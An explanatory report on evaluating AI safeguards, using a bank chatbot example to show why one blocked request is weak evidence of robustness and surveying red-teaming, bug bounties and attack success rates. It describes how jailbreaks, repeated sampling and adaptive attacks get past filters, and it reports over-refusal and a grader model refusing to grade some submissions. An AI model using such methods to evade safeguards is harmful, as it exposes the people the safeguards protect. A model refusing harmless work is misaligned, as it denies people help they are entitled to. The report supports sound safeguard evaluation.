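# Why single-example demonstrations overstate the strength of AI safeguards

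## What safeguards are and what it means to claim that one works

A safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Safeguards include training that teaches a model to refuse, filters on its inputs or outputs, and software that monitors user accounts for signs of abuse. Developers and vendors often make the case for a safeguard by showing an audience the system refusing a harmful request. Such a showcase example, meaning one blocked request that the presenter chose and offers as evidence, may be genuine, but the conclusions it supports depend on what the safeguard consists of and exactly what the presenter claims about it.

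Suppose a bank buys a chatbot from a vendor to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The chatbot can look up any account in the bank's records, so the contract contains one absolute rule, that the chatbot must never reveal one customer's balance to another. The chatbot is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write plausible replies. The vendor can try to enforce the rule in several places.

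### The layers

Refusal training changes the model itself. After its first round of training, a language model hasn't learned which requests to decline, so developers train it further on examples of good refusals and reward answers that people or other AI systems rate as acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that these methods change how the model responds without removing the underlying ability. It also warns that later training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo them, and that the model may comply with a harmful request if it is reworded.

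Refusal rates can still improve a good deal from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity attack prompts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Part of that gap comes from how OpenAI built the set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that other AI models wrote the prompts with instructions to defeat past GPT models, so a low score for the older model was to be expected.

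The vendor can also write the rule down. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places ahead of every conversation, and the bank's would include a line forbidding the disclosure of other people's balances. The line works only to the extent that the model follows it. How much written instructions help seems to depend on the model. OpenAI tested several models in realistic office software, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut the overall rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate of leaking data did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). The difficulty in those tests came from things like ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not from users trying to break the rule, which is probably a harder problem.

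A guardrail model is a separate classifier that checks a system's inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as unsafe. In OpenAI's image generator, a monitor checks the input text and images, then checks the finished image before the user sees it, and a violation at either point stops the process. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the same arrangement for text. Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, for example. It had its Claude models generate many example requests and answers from that list, then used them to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Of 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

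What a guardrail model can block depends on what it reads. An input filter judges the request before any answer exists, while an output filter that reads only the answer doesn't see the request. At the bank, such an output filter might see a sentence containing a sum of money but couldn't tell whose money it is. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* had a weakness of this kind. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaces the separate check on the answer with a classifier that reads the answer along with the preceding conversation.

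Reading every conversation carefully is expensive, so both that system and OpenAI's work in two stages. At OpenAI, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and only flagged material goes to a slower reasoning model that can block the answer. The slower model therefore never checks anything the fast classifier misses.

Account monitoring tracks a user's behavior over time, which the other layers cannot do. OpenAI points out that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into something harmful. When an account crosses a risk threshold, the company may review it by machine or by hand, then tighten the filters on it, restrict what it can do or ban it. However, monitoring may detect misuse too late. The bank would surely notice a customer who had asked about forty different accounts, but it might notice only after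 the chatbot had answered one of those questions.

Besides these four layers, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or control who gets access to a model. The bank could also restrict the chatbot's lookups to the logged-in user's account, which would protect balances better than any filter. The example assumes that the vendor has not done this.

Developers stack the layers so that an attacker must beat several at once. Stacking helps less when the layers fail on the same inputs. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still do. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

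Stacking safeguards also makes a refusal harder to interpret, because an observer cannot tell which layer produced it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested OpenAI's model on requests for help in evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all of them. An early version with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1%, although previous models in the same condition had refused everything. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A demonstration of the full system would have looked the same before and after this fix, even though one layer had blocked almost none of these requests before it.

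### Attacks, and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a safeguard across a wide range of forbidden requests. Developers worry about these most because an attacker has to find only one and can then ask for nearly anything.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the model act against the user's wishes. (OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for users' attempts to override the developer's or operator's instructions.) At the bank, a customer who talks the chatbot out of its rule has jailbroken it, while a stranger who plants a message in a document that the chatbot reads on a customer's behalf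 has carried out a prompt injection. A test that covers one of these attacks may not cover the other.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The usual result is an attack success rate, which has two easily confused meanings. It can be the share of attempts that succeed, as in Anthropic's 4.4% of 10,000 prompts, or the share of target requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once in some number of tries. The second rate grows with the number of tries. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%.

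OpenAI used the second meaning when it reported prompt injection tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The estimated rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra over 15 attempts per scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That 8.5% could not be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 4.4% even if the attacks and models were the same.

A system can also easily get a low attack success rate by refusing everything. A bank chatbot that declined every question would pass any demonstration of the balance rule. Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal. Anthropic's first prototype did this too often; the improved version raised refusals by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Safeguards that block more dangerous requests often block more harmless ones too. On a set of biology questions that SecureBio ran for the GPT-6 Astra release, Astra refused 82.9% of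 dangerous requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI cautions that some of the high robustness scores of a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

These numbers mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. For biological weapons, one attacker OpenAI has in mind is a novice pursuing a known pathogen. It expects such a person to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past a single layer. For the bank, however, one disclosed balance is already the entire harm. Its attacker might be a curious relative with a free evening or a fraud ring with scripts and hundreds of accounts, and a safeguard could be adequate against the relative but useless against the ring. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*,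 from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and says it is also valuable to state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume.

### One case and every case

The vendor presents the product at the bank. A vendor employee logs in as one customer and asks the chatbot for another customer's balance. The chatbot declines, and the vendor tells the bank that its protection is robust.

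The claim that a safeguard is robust covers every input available to an attacker under the threat model, a set denoted here by *X*. An input is a failure if it gets the chatbot to reveal someone else's balance, and robustness in the strict sense means that *X* contains no failures. The demonstration shows only that one member of *X* was not a failure on one occasion. A single success cannot prove robustness, because one failure anywhere in *X* would refute it.

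No one can show that a safeguard works by testing it on every possible message. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸⁰ twenty-word messages are possible. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to test.

Some universal claims can be proved without trying every input. If the chatbot had no access to other customers' records, no wording could make it reveal their balances. Learned filters have no comparable guarantee, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

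Anthropic's own tests show the asymmetry. The company first offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype, which it defined as a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demo of a model guarded by the same technique, with eight questions and 339 participants. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

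The demo was easier for attackers than a real attack would be, since they got quick feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. So the result does not show that a criminal would have succeeded. But it did settle whether a universal jailbreak of that system existed, which thousands of hours of failed attempts on the prototype could not have done.

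Careful developers word their claims accordingly. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the off-limits targets that the testers had planted, but the company still warned that zero observed attacks did not establish how the model would behave in real-world settings. OpenAI also considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, and says it aims to make them hard to find. This amounts to claiming that attackers with a given amount of skill, time and access will probably not find a failure, which is more modest and more believable than claiming strict robustness. But it is still a claim about what a determined search would find, and the vendor at the bank has not done such a search.

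To conclude from the refusal on the screen that the safeguard is strong, the bank has to assume several things that the vendor never stated. It has to assume that the chatbot would refuse the same request again tomorrow, although language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. It also has to assume that other wordings of the request would fail, including ones that nobody at the vendor has thought of, and that an adaptive attack would fail too, meaning one designed or tuned against this particular filter after studying how it reacts. Finally, it has to assume that the vendor scored the reply correctly. If a chatbot declines to give the figure but adds that the account is overdrawn, its reply looks very much like a refusal even though it discloses information about the account.

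## How much evidence one blocked request carries

The refusal at the vendor's presentation is some evidence that the safeguard is strong, and the bank can estimate how much by calculating a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing a refusal if the safeguard is strong, divided by the probability of seeing one if it is weak. A ratio of 1 means that a refusal was equally likely either way, so the bank has learned nothing about the safeguard's strength. The higher the ratio is above 1, the more the refusal favors a strong safeguard.

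### One attack drawn at random

Suppose a strong safeguard blocks 99% of attacks and a weak one blocks 50%. Someone draws one attack at random from all those the chatbot would meet in service, and the chatbot blocks it. A strong safeguard is 0.99 / 0.50, or 1.98, times as likely as a weak one to produce this result. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the bank multiplies its earlier odds that the safeguard is strong by this likelihood ratio. If it began with even odds, the odds are now 1.98 to 1, a probability of about 66%. There is still roughly a one in three chance that the safeguard blocks only half of all attacks.

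The ratio is so low because weak safeguards block attacks too. If the weak safeguard blocks a share *q* of attacks, one block can favor a better safeguard by a factor of at most 1/*q*, even if the better one blocks every attack. For a weak safeguard that blocks 90% of attacks, which is still far too few for the bank's absolute rule, the limit is 1.11.

If someone draws ten attacks independently at random and the chatbot blocks all ten, the ratio is 1.98¹⁰, or about 926 to 1. Against the safeguard that blocks 90%, the same ten blocks give a ratio of only about 2.6 to 1. The number of tests a buyer needs therefore depends on the best safeguard the buyer would still reject.

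### When the presenter chooses

Vendors choose which examples to show. Suppose the vendor's staff rehearse with ten attacks the evening before and show the bank whichever one produced the best refusal. The weak safeguard lets all ten through with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so it gives them at least one block to show 99.9% of the time. The strong safeguard practically always does. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 1.001, and a bank that started at even odds should raise its probability that the safeguard is strong from 50% to 50.02%.

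The vendor showed the bank only the best case from the rehearsals. A strong safeguard would probably have blocked all ten attacks and a weak one about five, so with the full list of results, the bank could almost certainly have told which of the two it was buying.

The damage the choice does depends on how bad the weaker safeguard is. The table gives the likelihood ratio in favor of a safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks over each of several weaker ones.

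| Share of attacks the weaker safeguard blocks | One attack drawn at random | Best of ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 1.001 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.000 |

A vendor can produce this effect in good faith. A presenter wants a request the audience will understand and a clear refusal, so they will drop a request that got a muddled answer. They may not even think of it as a failure.

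The bank usually won't know how the vendor chose its example. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor picked at random and a 50% chance that it picked the best of ten, the probability of a refusal was 99.5% under the strong safeguard and 75% under the weak one, a ratio of about 1.33. Uncertainty about the selection therefore removes most of the little evidence the bank had.

A bank employee could type a request that the vendor hasn't seen. The vendor then wouldn't have selected the request, but it still wouldn't be a random draw from real attacks. An employee with no experience of attacking chatbots will probably just ask for the balance, and a weak safeguard may handle blunt requests nearly as well as a strong one. If the weak safeguard blocks 95% of blunt requests and the strong one blocks 99.9%, a block is only about 1.05 times as likely with the strong safeguard as with the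 weak one.

### Asking again

All of this leaves out the randomness in a language model's answers. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favors likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same request generally gets the same answer. At ordinary settings, a refusal is one random sample from all the replies the model might have given.

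The earlier calculation of an attacker's chances over 15 attempts works for any number of them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* = 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. It reaches 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. A chatbot with this failure rate would refuse the request in the vendor's presentation 99 times out of 100, but it would probably reveal a balance to a fraud ring whose script sent the same question 300 times.

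The formula needs care, because real attempts are often not independent and *p* rarely stays the same. For one thing, requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, so the average is still 1%. An attacker who needs one particular answer and asks for it 300 times now succeeds with a probability of about 50%, not 95%, since repetition does nothing for half of the requests. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, and 300 repetitions are no better than one. (The bank can't take much comfort from this, because a thief who fails to get one customer's balance can ask for another's.)

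The layers of a safeguard also respond differently to repetition. A guardrail model usually gives the same input the same score, so repeating a request word for word may test only the language model behind the guardrail. Account monitoring lowers the attacker's chances if it cuts off a user after, for example, the twentieth suspicious question. Those chances rise if the attacker learns from each refusal and improves later attempts. The formula is a reasonable first estimate for someone who repeats the same request to a system that samples its answers and doesn't react to earlier attempts, but it may be too high or too low for anyone else.

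### Estimating the answers that did not appear

Sampling is a slow way to find rare answers. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the probability of such answers from the model's token probabilities. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With greedy decoding, none of the four gave a harmful answer to any request, so the attack success rate measured this way would be 0% for every model.

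A model can refuse under greedy decoding and still be fairly likely to do something else. If it begins a refusal with probability 0.7 and a compliant answer with probability 0.3, greedy decoding always produces the refusal, while about three in ten sampled answers would begin by complying. To measure this, Kapoor and colleagues built a tree of likely openings for each request. At each of eight steps, they kept the most likely tokens until these covered 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two tokens, which gives at most 2⁸, or 256, openings. The probability of an opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Another language model then labeled each opening harmful or safe, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

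The totals were 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of the two Qwen2.5 models, and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. A refusal under greedy decoding cannot distinguish Mistral from Llama, since both models always give one. If the estimates are right, a sampled refusal would favor Llama over Mistral by a likelihood ratio of only 0.998 / 0.789, or 1.26 to 1. Even Llama's 0.002 matters against a persistent attacker. If every attempt on every request succeeded at that rate, 300 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

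The estimate is probably not exact. Eight tokens are only about six words, so the grader was judging where an answer seemed to be heading, and some openings it labeled harmful might have led to something useless or even to a refusal. The tree also introduces an error in the other direction, because when the two most likely tokens cover less than 99% of the probability, it omits the rest and counts none of it as harmful.

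Kapoor and colleagues checked their estimates against real answers. They put 30 of the requests into each of 18 known jailbreak templates, drew 100 complete answers for every combination, and had a different model grade them. Combinations with higher estimates tended to produce harmful answers more often. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model. Choosing the template with the highest estimate for each request, rather than one at random, raised the actual success rate by a factor of 2.6 to 7.4.

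This is decent evidence that the method ranks prompts in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence that a score of 0.211 means a 21% chance of a harmful answer. The check also covered only requests inside jailbreak templates, while the 0.211 is for plain requests. In another of their experiments, an automated attack that tries many prompts found at least one successful prompt in 73.3% of runs against a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. When the attack had to submit only the prompt with the highest estimated probability of harm, the success rate was 31.7%. So the prompt with the highest estimate often failed to produce the full harmful answer.

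The estimates for plain requests are also a poor guide to how a model holds up under attack. Mistral was by far the worst of the four models on plain requests, though all four had looked identical in the first test. With the templates, however, its highest scores averaged 0.78, compared with 0.91 for both Qwen models and 0.14 for Llama. In actual sampling with all 18 templates, Mistral and the two Qwen models each gave at least one harmful answer to every request tested, and Llama did so for 76.7% of them.

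All four models are small, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and none had a separate filter in front of it. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders mostly can't apply it to commercial chatbots. The study establishes that models with very different chances of answering can give identical refusals, but it doesn't show how large those chances are in commercial systems.

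In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they ran it with. When they sent each request once, none succeeded under any of their three grading methods. They then sent each request 100 times and used each method to decide whether the request had succeeded.

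The success rate was 100% under a simple keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 80% under a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% under a Qwen3 model that followed written criteria for how specific and convincing an answer was. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%, judging them subjectively without formal criteria.

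The gap between 42% and 100% arises partly because the keyword check is easy to pass. Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. Elsewhere in the same study, one kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the keyword check and 2.7% of the time according to the Qwen3 grader. Of the 50 answers to that attack that the researchers examined, 31 only restated the request.

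A grader's mistakes also accumulate with repeated tries, by the same formula. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader which wrongly passes 1% of unsuccessful answers, independently each time, would mark 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 tries and 63% after 100, even if the model never failed. Anyone who samples a model hundreds of times therefore needs a much more accurate grader than someone who samples it once, or a person to read the answers it passes.

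The most conservative of the four figures is 42%. If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt would produce that figure over 100 attempts, and a model that failed at that rate would pass a single live demonstration more than 99 times in 100. The requests almost certainly varied in difficulty, so 0.5% is only an illustration.

A second experiment in the study hints at how much requests vary in difficulty. On Vicuna-7B, another small model, one published attack succeeded on 32% of requests when the model answered each once and on 66% when it answered each five times. If every request had the same 32% chance on each attempt, five answers should have succeeded on about 85%. This shortfall would be expected if some requests are much harder than others, but the experiment used 50 requests and was run only once, so chance could explain part of it.

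The repeated-sampling result comes from one run of 50 requests on one old model, and Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance for it. They also leave open how many of the extra successes were real harmful answers and how many were junk that the grader wrongly counted. It would be a mistake to apply the 42% or the 50% to a current product with several layers of filters. But the single-answer test of the same model gave 0 successes out of 50, and a buyer who had seen only that result would not have known what 100 attempts could produce.

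### Why one case persuades people

The arithmetic here is simple, but psychologists have found that people's intuitions about problems of this kind are badly wrong. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first published in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (2013) asked fellow researchers how likely it was that a statistically significant result from an experiment on 20 people would be significant again in a repeat with 10 more people. The typical answer was about 85%. If the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggests, the correct answer is slightly under one half. A large random sample will usually resemble the population it comes from (the law of large numbers), and the researchers were behaving as if the same were true of small samples.

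People without research training make a similar mistake. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems describes one hospital with 15 births a day and another with 45, and asks which will have more days when at least 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the small hospital, where this happens on about 30% of days, compared with 12% at the large one, because small samples tend to be further from the average. Most people answered that the two would be about equal.

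A second problem with a demonstration is that its single case was selected. A 1980 experiment by the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett suggests that warning the audience is not enough to correct for this. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, participants read one vivid story about a person who abused the welfare system, and their attitudes toward welfare became less favorable whether the researchers had described the person as typical of welfare recipients or as atypical. Perfors (2006), in *Mass media and the representativeness heuristic*, describes a companion result in which participants watched a taped interview with a prison guard who held extreme views. They drew conclusions about the whole prison system, although the researchers had told them in advance that most guards were quite different.

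If people respond to demonstrations in the same way, a vendor that says "individual results may vary" before its showcase example does little to correct the impression the example leaves.

Generalizing from one case is sometimes reasonable. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked 46 students to imagine exploring an unknown island. Some students read that one sample of a newly found chemical element conducted electricity, and their most common guess was that 100% of the element on the island would conduct. This is sensible because samples of an element are alike in such respects. Students were more careful about traits they expected to vary. They gave less extreme estimates after reading about 20 obese members of a tribe, or 20 blue birds of one species, than after reading about a single sample of the element.

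A chatbot demonstration may mislead because the audience expects a safeguard to be as consistent as ordinary software. If a login page rejects one wrong password, it will almost certainly reject the next, and a bank's staff have spent their careers with systems like that. But a safeguard built on a language model varies with the wording of a request and from one attempt to the next. Someone who doesn't know this could reasonably conclude that one refusal is enough to show the safeguard works.

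Another experiment in the same paper gives some hope that the assumption can change. In it, 157 students advised David, a young man choosing between two colleges. David's friends had spent much longer at the colleges and preferred one of them, but he preferred the other after visiting each for a day. Of the students who read this version, 74% told him to follow his own impressions. In a second version, David had chosen what to see on each campus by dropping a pencil blindly on a list. The share fell to 56%, and more students mentioned that a day was too small a sample.

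Nisbett and colleagues point out the irony that a random selection of things to see is better evidence than an arbitrary one, yet it persuaded fewer people, apparently because the pencil reminded them that chance was involved. An honest vendor might explain that the chatbot samples its answers, that the staff tried ten requests, and that this is one of the seven it refused. That gives the bank far better information than a rival's single perfect refusal, but the rival may likewise be more persuasive.

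*Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014), a working paper on consumer decisions, reports that high stakes can make people more or less careful with evidence, depending on why they care. Participants chose between options, such as two insurance policies for a trip abroad, where statistics favored one and a personal story favored the other. Greater involvement made them rely less on the story when they didn't feel personally at risk, but more when the involvement came from a sense of vulnerability. The researchers attribute the greater reliance to stronger emotional engagement. A bank that is frightened of a data leak might therefore be more easily reassured by a vivid refusal than a bank that regards the purchase as routine.

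That last step is speculative, and so is applying these experiments directly to AI safeguards. They concerned welfare, prisons, colleges and insurance, often with students as participants, and a bank's security team would presumably ask harder questions than students would. However, professional training didn't protect the researchers Tversky and Kahneman questioned from this kind of error, even on questions about their own line of work.

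### What a demonstration is good for

A showcase example is much stronger evidence against the possibility that there is no working safeguard at all. Suppose an unprotected chatbot would decline only 1% of attacks, as in the first row of the table above. One block on a randomly drawn attack then favors the strong safeguard over the unprotected chatbot by 99 to 1, and even a block picked as the best result from ten attacks favors it by about 10 to 1. The bank can reasonably conclude that the product contains some mechanism that can stop some requests of this kind, which is useful to know when people doubted that a new type of safeguard could work at all.

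The vendor can strengthen this evidence by sending the same request with the safeguard switched off and repeating both versions several times. If the chatbot keeps giving out the balance without the safeguard and keeps refusing with it, the audience has good reason to think that the safeguard caused the refusals for that request. Without the comparison, the audience can't rule out that the refusal came from another layer, as in SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's model.

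Demonstrations are also good for explaining how a safeguard works. The vendor can show the bank which layer stopped the request, what that layer had read, what the customer sees and what record reaches the bank's staff, none of which appears in a table of attack success rates. Someone in the audience may notice that the output filter can't identify whose balance it is checking, and asking about that could help the bank more than seeing another hundred refusals.

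A demonstration in which the safeguard fails is highly informative. A randomly drawn attack gets past the strong safeguard 1% of the time and past the weak one 50% of the time, so a single failure favors "weak" by 50 to 1, while a single block favors "strong" by only about 2 to 1. A failure on a request that the vendor picked and rehearsed is even more damaging, because a vendor can nearly always find one request that even a weak safeguard blocks. It makes sense for the bank to ask for the easy case first, because it can end the meeting if the chatbot reads out a stranger's balance to a customer who simply asks for it.

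## How developers and outside testers validate safeguards

After the presentation, the bank asks the vendor for stronger evidence than a single refusal. The vendor could send, roughly from weakest to strongest, sample transcripts, results on a static test set, results from automated attack software, the outcome of a paid bug bounty, a report by outside experts, or records from products already in service. The order can vary because a bounty that no skilled attacker entered can be weaker evidence than a well-made static test set.

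### Transcripts and fixed test sets

A sample transcript is a written example chosen to show a safeguard working. It gives no failure rate because nobody counts how many attempts succeeded or failed. Ten transcripts are hardly better than one, since a vendor whose safeguard blocks only half of all attacks can collect ten refusals in about twenty attempts.

Transcripts are more useful after a systematic test, when they can help explain what a rate includes. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening. But SecureBio found that in some of these conversations the model swapped the dangerous genetic sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping. Anyone looking only at the refusal rate would count that as full compliance. It is perhaps a partial refusal, although SecureBio points out that the advice could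 still carry over to a dangerous sequence.

A static test set is a fixed list of attack prompts that someone wrote before the safeguard under test existed, or without regard to it. Testers send every prompt to the system, a grader labels each answer, and the result is the share of answers that were safe. OpenAI has a section on such tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and a separate one on attacks that unfold over several messages. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model about its abilities, risks and safeguards.)

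A fixed list is useful mainly because testers can run it again. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and tries them on new models, a practice software engineers call regression testing. Repeating a test can expose problems that no demonstration would. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, the "instant" version scored below its predecessor on a set of known jailbreaks. The company attributed some of the errors to the grader, but in the rest, the model seemed to have become worse at handling requests for illicit help.

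Static test sets also become less useful as models improve. For that same test, OpenAI started from a public set called StrongREJECT and removed every example on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Removing these examples makes differences between models easier to see but changes what the score means. If a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts and the tester drops 800 that every model passes, the model's score falls from 95% to 75% even though the model hasn't changed. A vendor could just as easily raise a score by adding prompts that every model passes.

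A fixed list of prompts can't measure how the bank's chatbot would fare against someone who has studied it, or against attacks invented since the list was written. Taking prompts from real use makes the list more realistic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used difficult requests from its production traffic and from human red teaming, though such a set presumably includes only requests that somebody noticed. Comparing results between studies is even harder. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation setups sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly.

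### Automated attack suites

An automated suite replaces the fixed list with software that generates attacks, often with the help of another language model. Some of these programs revise their attacks based on the target's answers. Automation lets testers make far more attempts than people could write by hand.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a large test of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The testers pursued 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, using four families of attack and making hundreds of thousands of attempts. When an attempt seemed to succeed, three judge models voted on whether it had. Both models resisted most attacks, but the testers concluded that the overall figures understate the remaining weakness.

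An overall success rate can hide a weakness to one kind of attack. If testers split their attempts evenly among four kinds, and three never work while the fourth works 20% of the time, the overall success rate is 5% per attempt. But an attacker who finds out which kind works will succeed 20% of the time. Successful attacks can also go unnoticed when testers recheck only the apparent successes, because this removes false ones without recovering any real ones that the first check missed.

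Developers use automated attacks both to find holes in their safeguards and to measure them. OpenAI improved the filters around GPT-5.6 to cover universal jailbreaks that its automated red teaming had found, and it ran new rounds with its latest attack programs for GPT-6 Astra. Fixing holes this way is sensible, but it makes the final score hard to interpret, because once a developer has fixed everything its own software can find, the same software will find very little, however many other holes remain.

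Outsiders can judge an automated test much better when they have the raw results. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defenses, comes with its grading rubric and a record of which harmful behaviors got through. It also comes with the attack prompts, because nobody could reproduce or audit the measurements without them. When a developer stacks safeguards, the record shows whether the layers miss the same attacks.

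Some academic tests make products look weaker than they are. Xin, Chen and colleagues write in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier studies reported high jailbreak success rates but tested only the models, without the content filters that companies usually put around them.

Other tests may measure the wrong thing. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize testing against clear product safety specifications over testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles. The bank has a clear specification that the chatbot must never reveal one customer's balance to another. The chatbot could score very well on a test suite made up mostly of attempts to make it insult people, even if the suite never tested that rule.

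### Bug bounties and the Constitutional Classifiers tests

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who break its system under agreed rules. People try things that no test designer thought of, and the prize gives them a reason to keep trying. The result is usually that nobody achieved a given goal in a given number of hours, so its value depends on who took part and how the company defined success. A bounty also can't reveal working attacks that people would rather keep to themselves.

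Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers, its input and output filters, show how much these details matter. The company tested the original technique three times and later tested a successor. The table compares these tests.

| Test | System under test | Effort | What counted as a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month bounty | Prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | One method that gets detailed answers to all ten questions | None |
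| Automated test | Updated filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 10,000 generated prompts | A single prompt that succeeds | 4.4%, against 86% without filters |
| Public demo, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | One method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions | One, on the last two days |
| Red teaming of the successor, 2026 | Redesigned filters | Over 1,700 hours | Answers to all eight questions, comparable in detail to an undefended model's | None |

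The bounty and the automated test covered different systems, so together they don't show that a practical filter withstood 3,000 hours of attack. The prototype that held out for two months in the bounty was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing to run. The 4.4% figure comes from the automated test of a version that Anthropic built to fix these problems, which still needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone.

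The drop from 86% to 4.4% is large, but about 440 of the 10,000 prompts still succeeded. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known and some designed specifically to get around classifiers. However, both the test prompts and the classifiers' training examples were machine-generated, and some of the training examples were rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The test prompts may therefore have resembled the training examples more closely than a determined person's attack would.

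In the public demo, the attackers were again people. Four participants got through all eight questions, but Anthropic judged that only one had a universal jailbreak. It called a second case borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and rework the method for some of the other questions. The remaining two used methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. The demo therefore produced one, two or four breaks, depending on whether the count includes the borderline case and the non-universal methods.

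With so few successes, a handful of grading errors could have changed the outcome. The automatic grader, a Claude model, compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards to check whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most of the people affected ran the grader again. Anthropic later regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have been graded differently by a corrected grader.

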